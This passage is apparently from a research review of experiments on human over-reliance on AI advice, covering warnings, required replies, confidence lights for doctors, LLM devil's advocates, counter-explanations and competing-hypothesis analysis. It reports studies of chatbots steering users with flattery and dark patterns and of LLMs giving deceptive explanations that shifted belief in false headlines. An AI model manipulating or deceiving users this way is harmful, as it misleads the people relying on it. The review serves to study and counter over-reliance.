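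Participants could also click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern. Four-fifths of them never flagged a manipulative message, and no intervention significantly changed this. Their ratings afterwards of how present dark patterns had been did not differ significantly between the groups either. The plain warnings therefore seem to have changed what people did without making them better at recognising manipulation. The flags are weak evidence for this, because someone who has just watched the dog bark at a message has little reason to report it herself, but the later ratings are more persuasive. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment with the opposite pattern, in which people who noticed that an assistant was steering their purchases still often chose the promoted product. If recognising manipulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting it, a course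 that teaches staff to spot it may do little for their decisions.

However, following a steered suggestion is not quite the same as over-reliance. The hotel was a poor choice by ordinary standards, but a suggestion that comes after a compliment may be good. Participants accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, and some of them were probably right to do so. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report how often people accepted suggestions that came without a dark pattern, so the warnings may have made participants warier of everything the chatbot proposed. General wariness is a weaker explanation for the hotel result, since participants had to choose one of the two hotels and could not refuse both.

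### What a required reply adds

For the participants who had to reply, the classifier missed about one in nine of the scripted dark patterns and raised about four alarms per person where the researchers had scripted no dark pattern. Each of these participants therefore had to type replies to roughly 13 warnings in 28 turns, and nearly a third of the warnings were false alarms by the standard of the script. People also tend to get used to repeated warnings, whether or not they have to answer them.

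Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply distracted people from the message they were supposed to examine, and that people who have to write about a choice may talk themselves into it. In the two choices between named products, such as the hotels, the group that had to reply followed the chatbot more often than any other group, though the researchers did not test this difference statistically. They measured neither attention nor reasoning, so both explanations remain guesses.

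A simpler explanation follows from the view that people over-rely on advice because of how they choose to spend their effort. A compulsory reply takes the same effort whether or not the person checks the advice, so it gives her no new reason to look up the hotels. It would give her one only if she couldn't answer without checking, for instance if she had to enter the price and rating of each hotel. No group had to write a reply of that kind.

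Requiring written reasons only from people who reject the AI's advice would probably increase over-reliance, as the extra effort of making corrections did in the labelling experiment. Requiring them only from people who accept the advice would discourage acceptance, even of good advice. In this experiment, everyone had to write a reply before deciding, so the requirement favoured neither choice.

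Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions also failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Questions about the AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a plan before they carry out a long task. In principle, a person can catch a misunderstanding more easily in the plan than in the finished work, but she can also approve the plan without checking it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help. Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each piece, they saw the source material, the AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: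 a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The draft always followed the plan, so any error in the plan also appeared in the draft.

After a first look, participants rated how ready the work was for use. What happened next depended on their group:

- *Assumptions*: they picked a step of the plan and said what the AI might have assumed in choosing it. They could select an answer from a list or write their own, and had to do this for at least one step.
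- *What-if*: they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- *Both*: they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- *Control*: they clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, which the researchers used to judge whether participants had found the error. Neither question had a right answer, so a participant in a hurry could get past the assumptions question by choosing any step and any option. Few seem to have rushed, since on average people examined several steps when they needed only one. But they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, which office workers reviewing a draft don't usually get.

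Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance the most. The group given that question missed the fewest planted errors, and the what-if group missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the main comparison does not show that either question was better than no question. The test also seems to have overstated the evidence, because the reported effect size implies about 285 independent observations, as if each of the 95 people in the two groups had been counted three times.

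A second analysis, in an appendix, accounts for these repeated answers and appears to contradict the first. In this analysis, accuracy adjusted for differences between people and tasks was lowest with the recommended intervention, the assumptions question, at 33%. It was 42% with both questions, 52% in the control group and 58% with the what-if question.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers mislabelled the outcome and these are the shares of wrong answers. Subtracting each from 100 gives 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, which matches the order in the main results. The same correction would also explain why accuracy on the tasks with planted errors is higher in the appendix but lower in the main results. If this is right, the assumptions question raised accuracy by 19 percentage points over the control group. But the appendix gives two very different *p*-values for that comparison (0.002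 and 0.33), so the experiment can't show whether the question helped until someone reanalyses the data.

The control group also had to write feedback, with the same prospect of a bonus, so the experiment measured what the questions add to a fairly careful review. Someone who glances at a plan and clicks "accept" might gain more from the questions, or might click through them too.

Interviews with 12 other people show how the assumptions question can help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a particular step and noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information missing from the source material. The participant had to compare the plan with the source to answer the question, so the extra effort was part of the check.

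The what-if question may draw people's attention away from the error. Someone choosing the most critical of six listed steps is thinking about those steps and has no particular reason to notice that one is missing. Imagining what would happen if a step failed also means assuming that the step was sound to begin with. Ghosh and colleagues themselves emphasise the effort of working out how one change would affect the rest of the plan. In the interviews, one participant complained that the question "interrupted my thought process".

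Answering both questions did not significantly reduce over-reliance compared with the control group either, but participants rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone. As with the forcing designs in the meal experiment, people's opinions of an intervention poorly predicted how well they performed with it.

### Leaving the explanation unfinished

Another way to make people think is to show only part of the AI's explanation and leave them to work out the remaining steps. They can still accept the answer without doing so, unless the software also requires the missing steps.

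Sander de Jong and colleagues tested such partial explanations in two experiments in 2025, with 264 and 210 participants. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete explanations reduced it further. This fits poorly with the idea that people need more friction. If effort protected them, the participants who had to fill the gaps should have done best.

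The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest why they did not. Suppose someone sees only the first half of the AI's route through a large maze. If the route runs through a wall in that half, she can spot the mistake as quickly as if she had the whole route, but if the mistake is in the second half, she has to find her own way to the exit or take the AI's word for it. The partial route saves her some of the work of checking, but the complete route saves her more because she doesn't have to work out what the software already had.

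There may still be a reason to hide it. Ghosh and colleagues note that explanations that leave people something to work out have sometimes supported longer-term learning, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered a recommendation. A hospital training junior doctors might therefore accept a few more errors on practice cases, where they harm no patient. The argument is much weaker when an experienced doctor is treating a real patient and mainly needs to find out whether the advice is wrong.

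### Traffic lights for doctors

A warning can also tell people which advice to doubt without requiring any effort from them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of *nudges*, small changes in presentation that leave people free to choose. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, but such training alone does not protect doctors from wrong advice. In an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong recommendations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 44 AI-trained doctors by 14 percentage points.

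The 72 doctors each worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation on each one. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. When the others opened the panel, they also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for the current case.

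According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a trial registry, three AI models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT were usually right 90% of the time, an average confidence of 85% would produce a red light. Doctors could ignore the light or never open the panel.

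The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence that the cues helped, though the benefit could be small. The score combines the final diagnosis with the alternatives a doctor considered, the findings she listed for and against them, and the next steps she proposed, so it does not measure over-reliance. A doctor could gain points by listing more evidence against a wrong diagnosis and still choose it. The trial tested the two cues together, so the gain may come from the light, the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, or both.

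Unlike a pause or a required reply, the light gives the doctor new information. On the effort account, a red light means this particular recommendation is more likely to be wrong, which makes checking it more worthwhile, and a green light lets her save her effort for other cases. The dog's bark has the same function. Such signals could help people tell good advice from bad, whereas a general warning would only make them more suspicious. But a signal works only as well as the system that produces it, and a doctor who learns to follow the light is still relying on AI, now a panel of three instead of one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which faulty monitors turned people away from accurate content.

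The light may have looked more dependable in the study than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors in the recommendations and the three models might never have made those errors themselves. In practice, the models would have to catch ChatGPT's own mistakes. One of the three was the same version of ChatGPT that the doctors were consulting, and the other two may well share some of its weaknesses, so all three could be confident in the same wrong diagnosis, which would give the doctor a green light.

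## Adversarial questioning of the AI's advice and the person's own view

Adversarial questioning means deliberately raising specific objections to advice before anyone acts on it. For example, a colleague might ask a doctor why a recommendation ignores the patient's kidney disease. The question directs her to a possible fault, whereas a red warning light would only indicate that the recommendation may be wrong.

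The designer of the procedure has to decide who asks the questions, what the questions challenge and whether the person must answer. A colleague or a second AI can ask them, or the person can work through a list alone. The questions can challenge the advice, the evidence behind it or the person's own reasons for agreeing with it. The person may have to answer before continuing or may be free to ignore them. The assumptions question that Ghosh and colleagues tested, for example, came from software, challenged the AI's plan and required an answer. Imagining the opposite conclusion, or a future in which the plan has failed, can serve a similar purpose, but these exercises mainly produce alternatives.

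An experiment on intelligence analysis favoured adversarial questioning, but tests of particular designs have had mixed results.

### A worked example

Suppose an aid agency has to get medicine to a town, and its AI system reports that the bridge on the main road has probably collapsed. The system cites three reports and recommends a detour that takes two days. The logistics officer could find this plausible and send the lorries the long way round. In this invented case, a colleague asks her four questions first:

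- *Source reliability*: where did the three reports come from? She opens them and finds that all three repeat one social media post, by someone who was not at the bridge.
- *Missing evidence*: if the bridge had collapsed, what else would she expect to see? Drivers would have turned back, and the town's hospital would have asked about its deliveries. She finds no sign of either, though the phone network has been unreliable.
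- *Hidden assumptions*: what must be true for the post to support the conclusion? The post mentions "the old bridge", and the AI took this to mean the one on the main road. The town has two bridges.
- *What would change the conclusion*: a photograph from today, or a driver who crossed this morning, would settle the matter. She phones a haulage firm.

The officer still doesn't know whether the AI is wrong. The haulage firm may tell her that the bridge has collapsed into the river, and then she should take the detour with more confidence than before.

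If she had been asked only "Is this assessment right?", she would not have known where to start, whereas finding out where three reports came from takes a few minutes. If people check advice only when checking is worth the effort, a specific question helps by making the check easier and more likely to reveal an error. It also brings contrary evidence to the attention of someone who would otherwise have stopped searching once she had an answer.

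Questioning the advice works only if the answer depends on whether the advice is right. If the bridge had collapsed, several people would probably have reported it independently, so asking where the reports came from helps establish whether it did. "Are you sure?" is as easy to ask about good advice as about bad, so someone who hears it every time can become warier of the AI (a higher *c*, in Berger and colleagues' terms) but gets no better at telling when it is wrong (the same *d′*).

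### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Groups questioned their own plans in this way long before AI. A *devil's advocate* is a member the group assigns to argue against the majority view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, cite evidence that the practice leads groups to re-examine their decisions more often and to make better ones.

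The psychologist Charlan Nemeth questioned whether someone who plays a critic achieves as much as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared the two. Each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so only the participant's beliefs about the speaker could change their effect.

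*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier study in which devil's advocates mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. People in that study didn't know the advocate's real opinion, which might have been why they were unmoved. The 2001 experiment therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to share it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of them. Even the advocate who believed the assigned position was less effective, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect of dissent.

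Nemeth suggests a reason in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She argues that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. Presumably people have little reason to work out a good reply if it can't change the other person's mind.

Other experiments on groups also favour real disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that it was better than devil's advocacy at stopping groups from seeking only information that supported their view. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Devil's advocacy made groups less likely to persist with a losing choice, but the reduction appeared in groups whose members had disagreed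 from the start. The effect of assigning a critic may therefore depend on whether group members already disagree.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants software to do the questioning, since a program that objects on instruction is a devil's advocate by design. However, Nemeth and colleagues measured how many good ideas people had, not whether they followed wrong advice. The logistics officer needs a question about sources, not a new idea, to discover that three reports share one origin, and the answer is the same whether or not the person asking doubts the AI. Sincerity probably matters more when a critic tries to change people's minds by argument than when the critic sends them to look something up.

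### Explanations phrased as questions

Software can turn an AI's explanation into a simple critical question. For example, it can change "The patient has flu because she has a headache" to "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that she has flu?" Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* with 204 participants, who judged whether statements were logically sound. Participants were better at spotting flawed statements with the questions than with ordinary explanations or no help.

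The result was early evidence that a question can do more than an explanation with the same content. But the AI in the experiment was always correct, so the experiment could not measure whether participants would over-rely on wrong advice. The questions are also limited to what the AI considered. If the AI overlooked the patient's kidney disease, the disease would be missing from its explanation and from any question made by rephrasing that explanation.

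Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, set out a much wider range of questions. They combined a scheme for Socratic questioning in classrooms with a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, and arrived at ten types:

- Some concern the evidence: whether the information about the case is complete, which parts of it are relevant, and whether the data that trained the AI represent people like this patient. Systems trained mostly on men, for instance, often misdiagnose heart disease in women.
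- Others concern the recommendation: whether it follows from the evidence, what the alternatives are, and how the model behaves near its thresholds. If a system treats patients differently from the age of 50, a doctor may want to think again about one who is 48.
- The rest concern the decision more broadly: the doctor's own assumptions, the patient's preferences, the consequences, and whether a smaller step, such as giving up smoking, could make a better outcome possible.

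The taxonomy is a guide to questions one could ask. A surgeon and four researchers in medicine and education thought it was relevant, but Fischer and colleagues did not test whether any of the questions improve decisions.

*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (2026) describes a prototype that the researchers showed to six spine specialists. It copied a system that doctors already use to choose treatments for chronic back pain, and added five questions. One question was when and where on the spine an earlier operation had taken place. The answer matters because the system lowers its prediction for new surgery when a patient has had surgery before, even though an operation from 20 years ago may be irrelevant.

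The specialists mostly doubted that the questions would help them. They already considered earlier operations routinely, and they thought some of the other factors, such as the patient's age, were less important. They thought the questions could be of some use as reminders at the end of a long day, or for inexperienced colleagues who might otherwise simply rely on the system.

Their reaction illustrates how questioning can become a ritual. A doctor who has answered the same obvious question about 50 patients will answer it about the next one without thinking, yet she will still be recorded as having reflected. The specialists wanted questions that fit the patient, raise something they wouldn't normally consider and have an answer they can act on. As with other interventions, their opinions may be a poor guide to how well the prototype works. But their criteria make sense if a question is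 supposed to start a search, because a question that nobody can answer, or that everyone has already answered, won't start one.

### Language models as devil's advocates

People who play devil's advocate risk annoying their colleagues, and some feel their place in the group is under threat. A language model has no place in the group to lose, so Chiang and colleagues gave the role to GPT-3.5, an early and now very outdated model, in an experiment on 350 people in 120 groups. Their earlier research had found that groups over-rely on AI even more than individuals do.

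Each group started with three members, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They first made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and voted. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with relatively few previous crimes out of RiskComp's training data. RiskComp's predictions in the experiment were right for only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. These defendants were one of four categories, and each group judged two people from each category, so RiskComp was right only about 56% of the time overall.

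Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, GPT-3.5 argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion. The interactive version sorted each message by whether it analysed the case and which side it took, and replied only to people defending the position being criticised.

Groups with an interactive critic of RiskComp made more accurate decisions than groups without any critic. The difference was 0.135 on a standardised scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.269. This was the only significant result among 12 comparisons (four designs on three outcomes), and it was barely significant, so it is weak evidence. None of the four designs significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions. Attacking the majority view had no clear effect on any of the three outcomes.

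Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp had discussions about 200 words longer than groups without a critic, but members found their teammates' contributions less precise and less useful. They also rated their own performance lower than any other groups did, although their decisions were the most accurate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made them uncomfortable.

Some groups stopped listening to the critic, which repeated itself and asked about facts missing from the defendants' profiles. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A better model would probably repeat itself less, but it would still have instructions to challenge every prediction, right or wrong. A group loses little by doubting an AI that is right only 56% of the time, but the same critic could do real damage if the AI were usually right.

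A model may be more useful as support for a person who already disagrees. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes discussions between people of unequal power, in which a language model played devil's advocate. One junior participant felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But another thought the discussion would have reached the same outcome with less energy without the AI. If sincere dissent is more effective than assigned dissent, encouraging people to voice their real doubts could help more than the model's own objections.

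### Questioning the person's own reasons

In most of these designs, the questions challenge the AI's advice. Tian, Amin and Yin instead used an AI to find weaknesses in the person's own reasoning (*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, 2026). Participants saw eight facts about each house and predicted whether it had sold for less than $100,000, between $100,000 and $200,000, or more than $200,000. They also ticked the facts that had led them to their prediction.

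A statistical model trained on real sales then tested those reasons. Let *y* be the price band a participant chose, *x* the facts she ticked and *P*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the model gives to *y* when it knows only those facts. For each fact *j* that she left out, the software calculates

Δ = *P*(*y* | *x* and *j*) − *P*(*y* | *x*).

Suppose she chooses the highest band because the house is large and has two fireplaces, and the model gives that choice a probability of 60%. If the poor kitchen lowers the probability to 48%, Δ is −0.12. The software asks about any fact that changes the probability by more than 0.04 in either direction, so it asks how her confidence would change if she added the kitchen to her reasons. (The figures for this house are invented.)

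She sees the model's estimate of the change, and how it compares with actual sales of similar houses, only after she answers with a slider. The software next asks about facts she did tick that make her choice less likely. Finally, it presents the strongest argument for a different price band, if the model gives that band a better-than-chance probability. She can revise her answer after each stage, but she never sees which band the model predicts.

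Tian and colleagues analysed data from 402 people, each randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group worked alone, one received the model's recommendation with an explanation, one saw evidence for and against each price band without a recommendation, and one answered the questions. Each person in the three groups with AI help used it for ten houses, and the model was right about eight of them.

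| | Plain recommendation | Questions about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Final answer differed from the model when it was right | 20% | 28% |
| Switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing | 41% | 24% |

Over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, both significantly, but accuracy did not improve, probably because the possible gain was smaller than the loss. The model was wrong about a fifth of the houses, so even if every error that people avoided had become a right answer, accuracy would have risen by only about 2.5 percentage points. People also went against the model more often on the four-fifths of houses it got right, which lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

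Berger and colleagues' formulas, applied to the average shares in the table's first two rows, give a *d′* of 0.39 with plain recommendations and 0.47 with questions, while *c* rises from −0.64 to −0.34. These shares include cases in which person and model agreed from the start, so the figures aren't comparable with those in their paper. By these measures too, the questions mainly made people more independent of the model, and there is little sign that people became better at telling when it was wrong.

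The most serious objection to adversarial questioning is that it can lead people to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. Microsoft's guidance for designers, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends showing questions beside AI output but warns that remedies for over-reliance can backfire and need testing with the system's users.

The questions may not have caused the drop in over-reliance. The software hid the model's prediction from the people it questioned. If one of them mistakenly placed a cheap house in the middle band, and the model had made the same mistake, she counted as over-relying on a prediction she had never seen. Hiding the prediction might therefore have lowered over-reliance without any questions. The group that saw evidence for and against each band provides a partial check, because the software hid the prediction from them too. Tian and colleagues report no significant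 difference in over-reliance between that group and the people who answered questions.

Among people who first disagreed with the model, 39% of those who saw evidence on both sides switched to its answer, compared with 24% of those who answered questions. This seems odd, because the questions attacked people's reasons for their answers. One possible explanation is that the software began with the facts on which it agreed with the person, then pointed out supporting facts they had missed. This may have left some people with a stronger case for their first answer, much as happened with Nemeth's participants when they faced a devil's advocate.

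The questions also took more mental effort than a plain recommendation. When Tian and colleagues asked 102 people which they would prefer, 75 chose the plain recommendation. Some people complained of too much information, and one said the questions "made me doubt my answers more".

The benefit of questions may depend on what people know. Among people at least somewhat familiar with the housing market, over-reliance was clearly lower with questions than with recommendations, but among the rest there was no difference. This is plausible, since someone who knows nothing about houses can't judge how much a poor kitchen matters. But the researchers examined five personal characteristics and several outcomes, so some differences between subgroups would probably have appeared by chance.

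### Objecting only when trust is high

A critic that objects to all AI advice will often object to good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to raise objections only when people seemed likely to accept advice too easily. Each participant answered 30 questions. Members of the public chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each question, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learnt the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

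In a first study without any intervention, trust predicted what people did on the next question. When doctors disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then varied the help according to trust. If a participant's last trust rating was above eight, the AI's answer came with a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. If the rating was below five, the answer came with an explanation supporting it. They tested each kind of help separately and then together, with 30 people in each group for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

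When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% across the three settings, one of which had an overconfident AI. Total inappropriate reliance (over-reliance plus under-reliance) fell by 19–36%, and accuracy improved by 8–20%. All these changes were statistically significant. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in inappropriate reliance of up to 38%, comes from the supporting explanations given when trust was low.

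In at least one setting, the total fell by more than over-reliance did, so people there must also have accepted more right advice after reading reasons to doubt it. The opposite happened with the house prices. The wording may explain the difference. In Srinivasan and Thomason's example, the AI first restates its diagnosis and the reasons for it, then mentions what else might be true. A doctor can compare this text with the patient's symptoms whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

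Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random, but their main comparison covers only the moments when trust was high. A counter-explanation on one question may affect whether a person still trusts the AI on the next, so the people who remained in the comparison may have differed between groups. Across all disagreements, whatever the level of trust, counter-explanations still helped in almost every case, but by less.

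Counter-explanations also worked less well when they accompanied every answer. With the overconfident AI, people who always received them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never received them. The researchers suggest that people examine objections less closely when they see them all the time, which would again turn the objections into a ritual. Showing counter-explanations only occasionally may keep people's attention for longer.

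The researchers also tested pauses without any new information. Participants with high trust saw the AI's answer and then had to wait ten seconds before making their final choice, which reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy on the science questions. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, before its answer appeared, did not help. People who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds, so some of the benefit of the explanations may have come from the wait.

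Outside an experiment, software would need a way to measure how much its user trusts it. The participants reported their trust after every question, once they had learned whether the AI was right, but a doctor may not learn this for weeks. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of the interaction, and none reliably identified when it was very high or very low.

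### When the questioner is an AI

In a final experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model. The model worked through each science question ten times and gave its most common answer. When a participant's trust was high, the software showed a counter-explanation taken from one of the attempts that had reached the other answer. Over-reliance at those moments was 42%, compared with 56% in a group without this help.

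If all ten attempts agreed, there was no counter-explanation to show. The method could therefore warn people when the model's answers varied, but not when it made the same mistake every time. Consistent mistakes are the dangerous ones because the model also appears most confident when it makes them. Using a different model as the critic should help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

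An AI critic can also introduce mistakes. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions about back-pain patients, a few of the questions mentioned facts, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the data. A doctor who knows the case would probably notice, but a plausible criticism is harder to dismiss. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 589 people judged news headlines. When the AI misjudged a headline, a deceptive explanation increased people's belief in false headlines and doubt about true ones more than the wrong verdict alone did. Those explanations were meant to deceive, and a critic's honest mistakes may be less persuasive. But a model instructed to object to correct advice also has to argue for a false conclusion, and people can over-rely on the critic too, as with the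 coloured lights.

The risk is smaller if the critic asks questions and the person answers them using evidence that neither AI produced. If a second AI had asked the logistics officer, "Who crossed the bridge this morning?", the haulage firm would have given her the right answer even if the second AI shared all of the first one's mistakes.

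## Generating alternative scenarios and explanations

Generating alternatives means working out what else could be true, or what else could happen, so that a person can compare the AI's answer with other possibilities. Without them, she can find several faults in the AI's conclusion and still accept it because she has no other answer. The logistics officer who learns that three reports share one source has good reason to doubt them, but she still has only one account of what happened to the bridge.

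Suppose an AI examines a satellite image of three long vehicles under camouflage netting in a forest clearing, and labels it a missile deployment. The analyst who has to report on the image could consider three kinds of alternative, all of which people sometimes call "counterfactual":

- *A rival explanation* of the same evidence. The vehicles might carry parts of a temporary bridge, or they might be decoys.
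- *A different outcome*. Even if the vehicles are missile launchers, the army might withdraw them after an exercise without firing anything.
- *A counterfactual explanation* of the AI's output, which software usually produces. It describes a change to the input that would have changed the label, such as "If the vehicles were two metres shorter, the label would be 'transport lorries'."

These methods are easy to mistake for one another. An analyst who writes three scenarios for what the army will do with its missiles has accepted the AI's label in all three. A counterfactual explanation can accurately show that the AI relied on the vehicles' length even when the label is wrong, because bridge carriers are long too. The explanation helps the analyst only if she then asks what else is that long, which is a search for rival explanations.

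### Testing the label against its rivals

The best-known procedure for comparing rival explanations is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. As Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes it, most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it and stop if it does. They can easily miss that the same evidence supports other answers. ACH has eight steps, built around a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. A shorter version for the satellite image would go like this:

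1. *Set the AI's conclusion aside.* The analyst writes down "three long vehicles under netting", not "three launchers".
2. *Produce rivals.* Heuer recommends asking a group with different backgrounds, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He also warns against dropping a hypothesis only because nothing supports it yet. If the vehicles are good decoys, the analyst should not expect to see any sign of it.
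3. *Ask what each rival predicts*, including things that ought to be visible but are not.
4. *Find the evidence that discriminates*, meaning evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than under another.
5. *Revise.* The analyst checks whether her conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong, and notes what future observation would change it.

The fourth step is the least intuitive. Heuer compares it to taking a patient's temperature. A fever is good evidence that the patient is ill, but it does little to show which illness she has, because many illnesses cause fever.

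Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is a piece of evidence, then

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*) ÷ *P*(*E*).

Here *P*(*E* | *H*) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and *P*(*E*) is the average of that likelihood over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If every hypothesis makes the evidence equally likely, *P*(*E* | *H*) equals *P*(*E*), so the two cancel and the probability of *H* doesn't change.

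The table applies the rule to three pieces of evidence about the clearing in turn. The figures are invented and are based on the assumptions that the vehicles must be one of these three things and that, once we know which, the pieces of evidence are independent of each other.

| | Missile launchers | Bridge carriers | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability at the start** | **60%** | **30%** | **10%** |
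| Chance of netting over the vehicles | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Probability after the netting** | **60%** | **30%** | **10%** |
| Chance of deep ruts in the track | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| **Probability after the ruts** | **66%** | **33%** | **1%** |
| Chance of a new path to the river | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| **Probability after the path** | **25%** | **75%** | **under 1%** |

The netting fits missile launchers very well, but it fits the other explanations equally well, so neither it nor ten more observations like it should make an analyst more confident in the AI's label. The ruts count against decoys, which are light, but they don't help distinguish launchers from bridge carriers. Only the path to the river does, and it makes bridge carriers the more likely explanation.

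Evidence that fits every explanation in the table can still be useful. The netting would count against an explanation missing from the table, such as parked timber lorries. The path to the river also fits all three explanations, since soldiers with missiles need water too, but it helps distinguish between them because it is much more likely under one.

The AI's label is evidence, but if the AI would apply the label "missile launcher" to any long military vehicle under netting, the analyst should give the label no weight in choosing between a launcher and a bridge carrier. High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the images used to test the AI may have included few bridge carriers.

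### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have found that explaining why something might happen makes it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's history and explained why he might later have done something, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical but still rated it as more likely afterwards. An AI that gives reasons for its answer may have a similar effect, though reading an explanation takes less thought than writing one.

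One remedy is to have people consider the opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A plausible reason is that people who are already trying to be fair don't know what to do differently when told to be fair, whereas "What if the reverse were true?" gives them a task.

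The same method also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. Someone who has already seen the AI's answer is in a similar position, since they can no longer form their own judgment first.

Many questions have no single opposite. If an analyst thinks an image shows missile launchers, the opposite is only "not missile launchers", which is hard to imagine. Hirt and Markman therefore tested whether considering any alternative, not just the opposite, would work. In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, whose records showed no link between taking risks and doing well. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters then estimated a correlation of 0.65, compared with −0.17 for those who explained why they might make worse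 ones and 0.32 for those who explained nothing.

Other students explained two of the three possible relationships (positive, negative or none). Their estimates all fell between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they had explained. If they had averaged the two explanations, those who explained "negative" and "none" would have given lower estimates than those who explained "positive" and "none". Students who explained two relationships were also no less confident in their estimates than the other students, so the second explanation had not just confused them. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining one alternative prompts people to think of others.

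The alternative has to be believable. In May and June 1993, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one Major League Baseball division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos, one of the favourites, would win it.

| What the fans explained first | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
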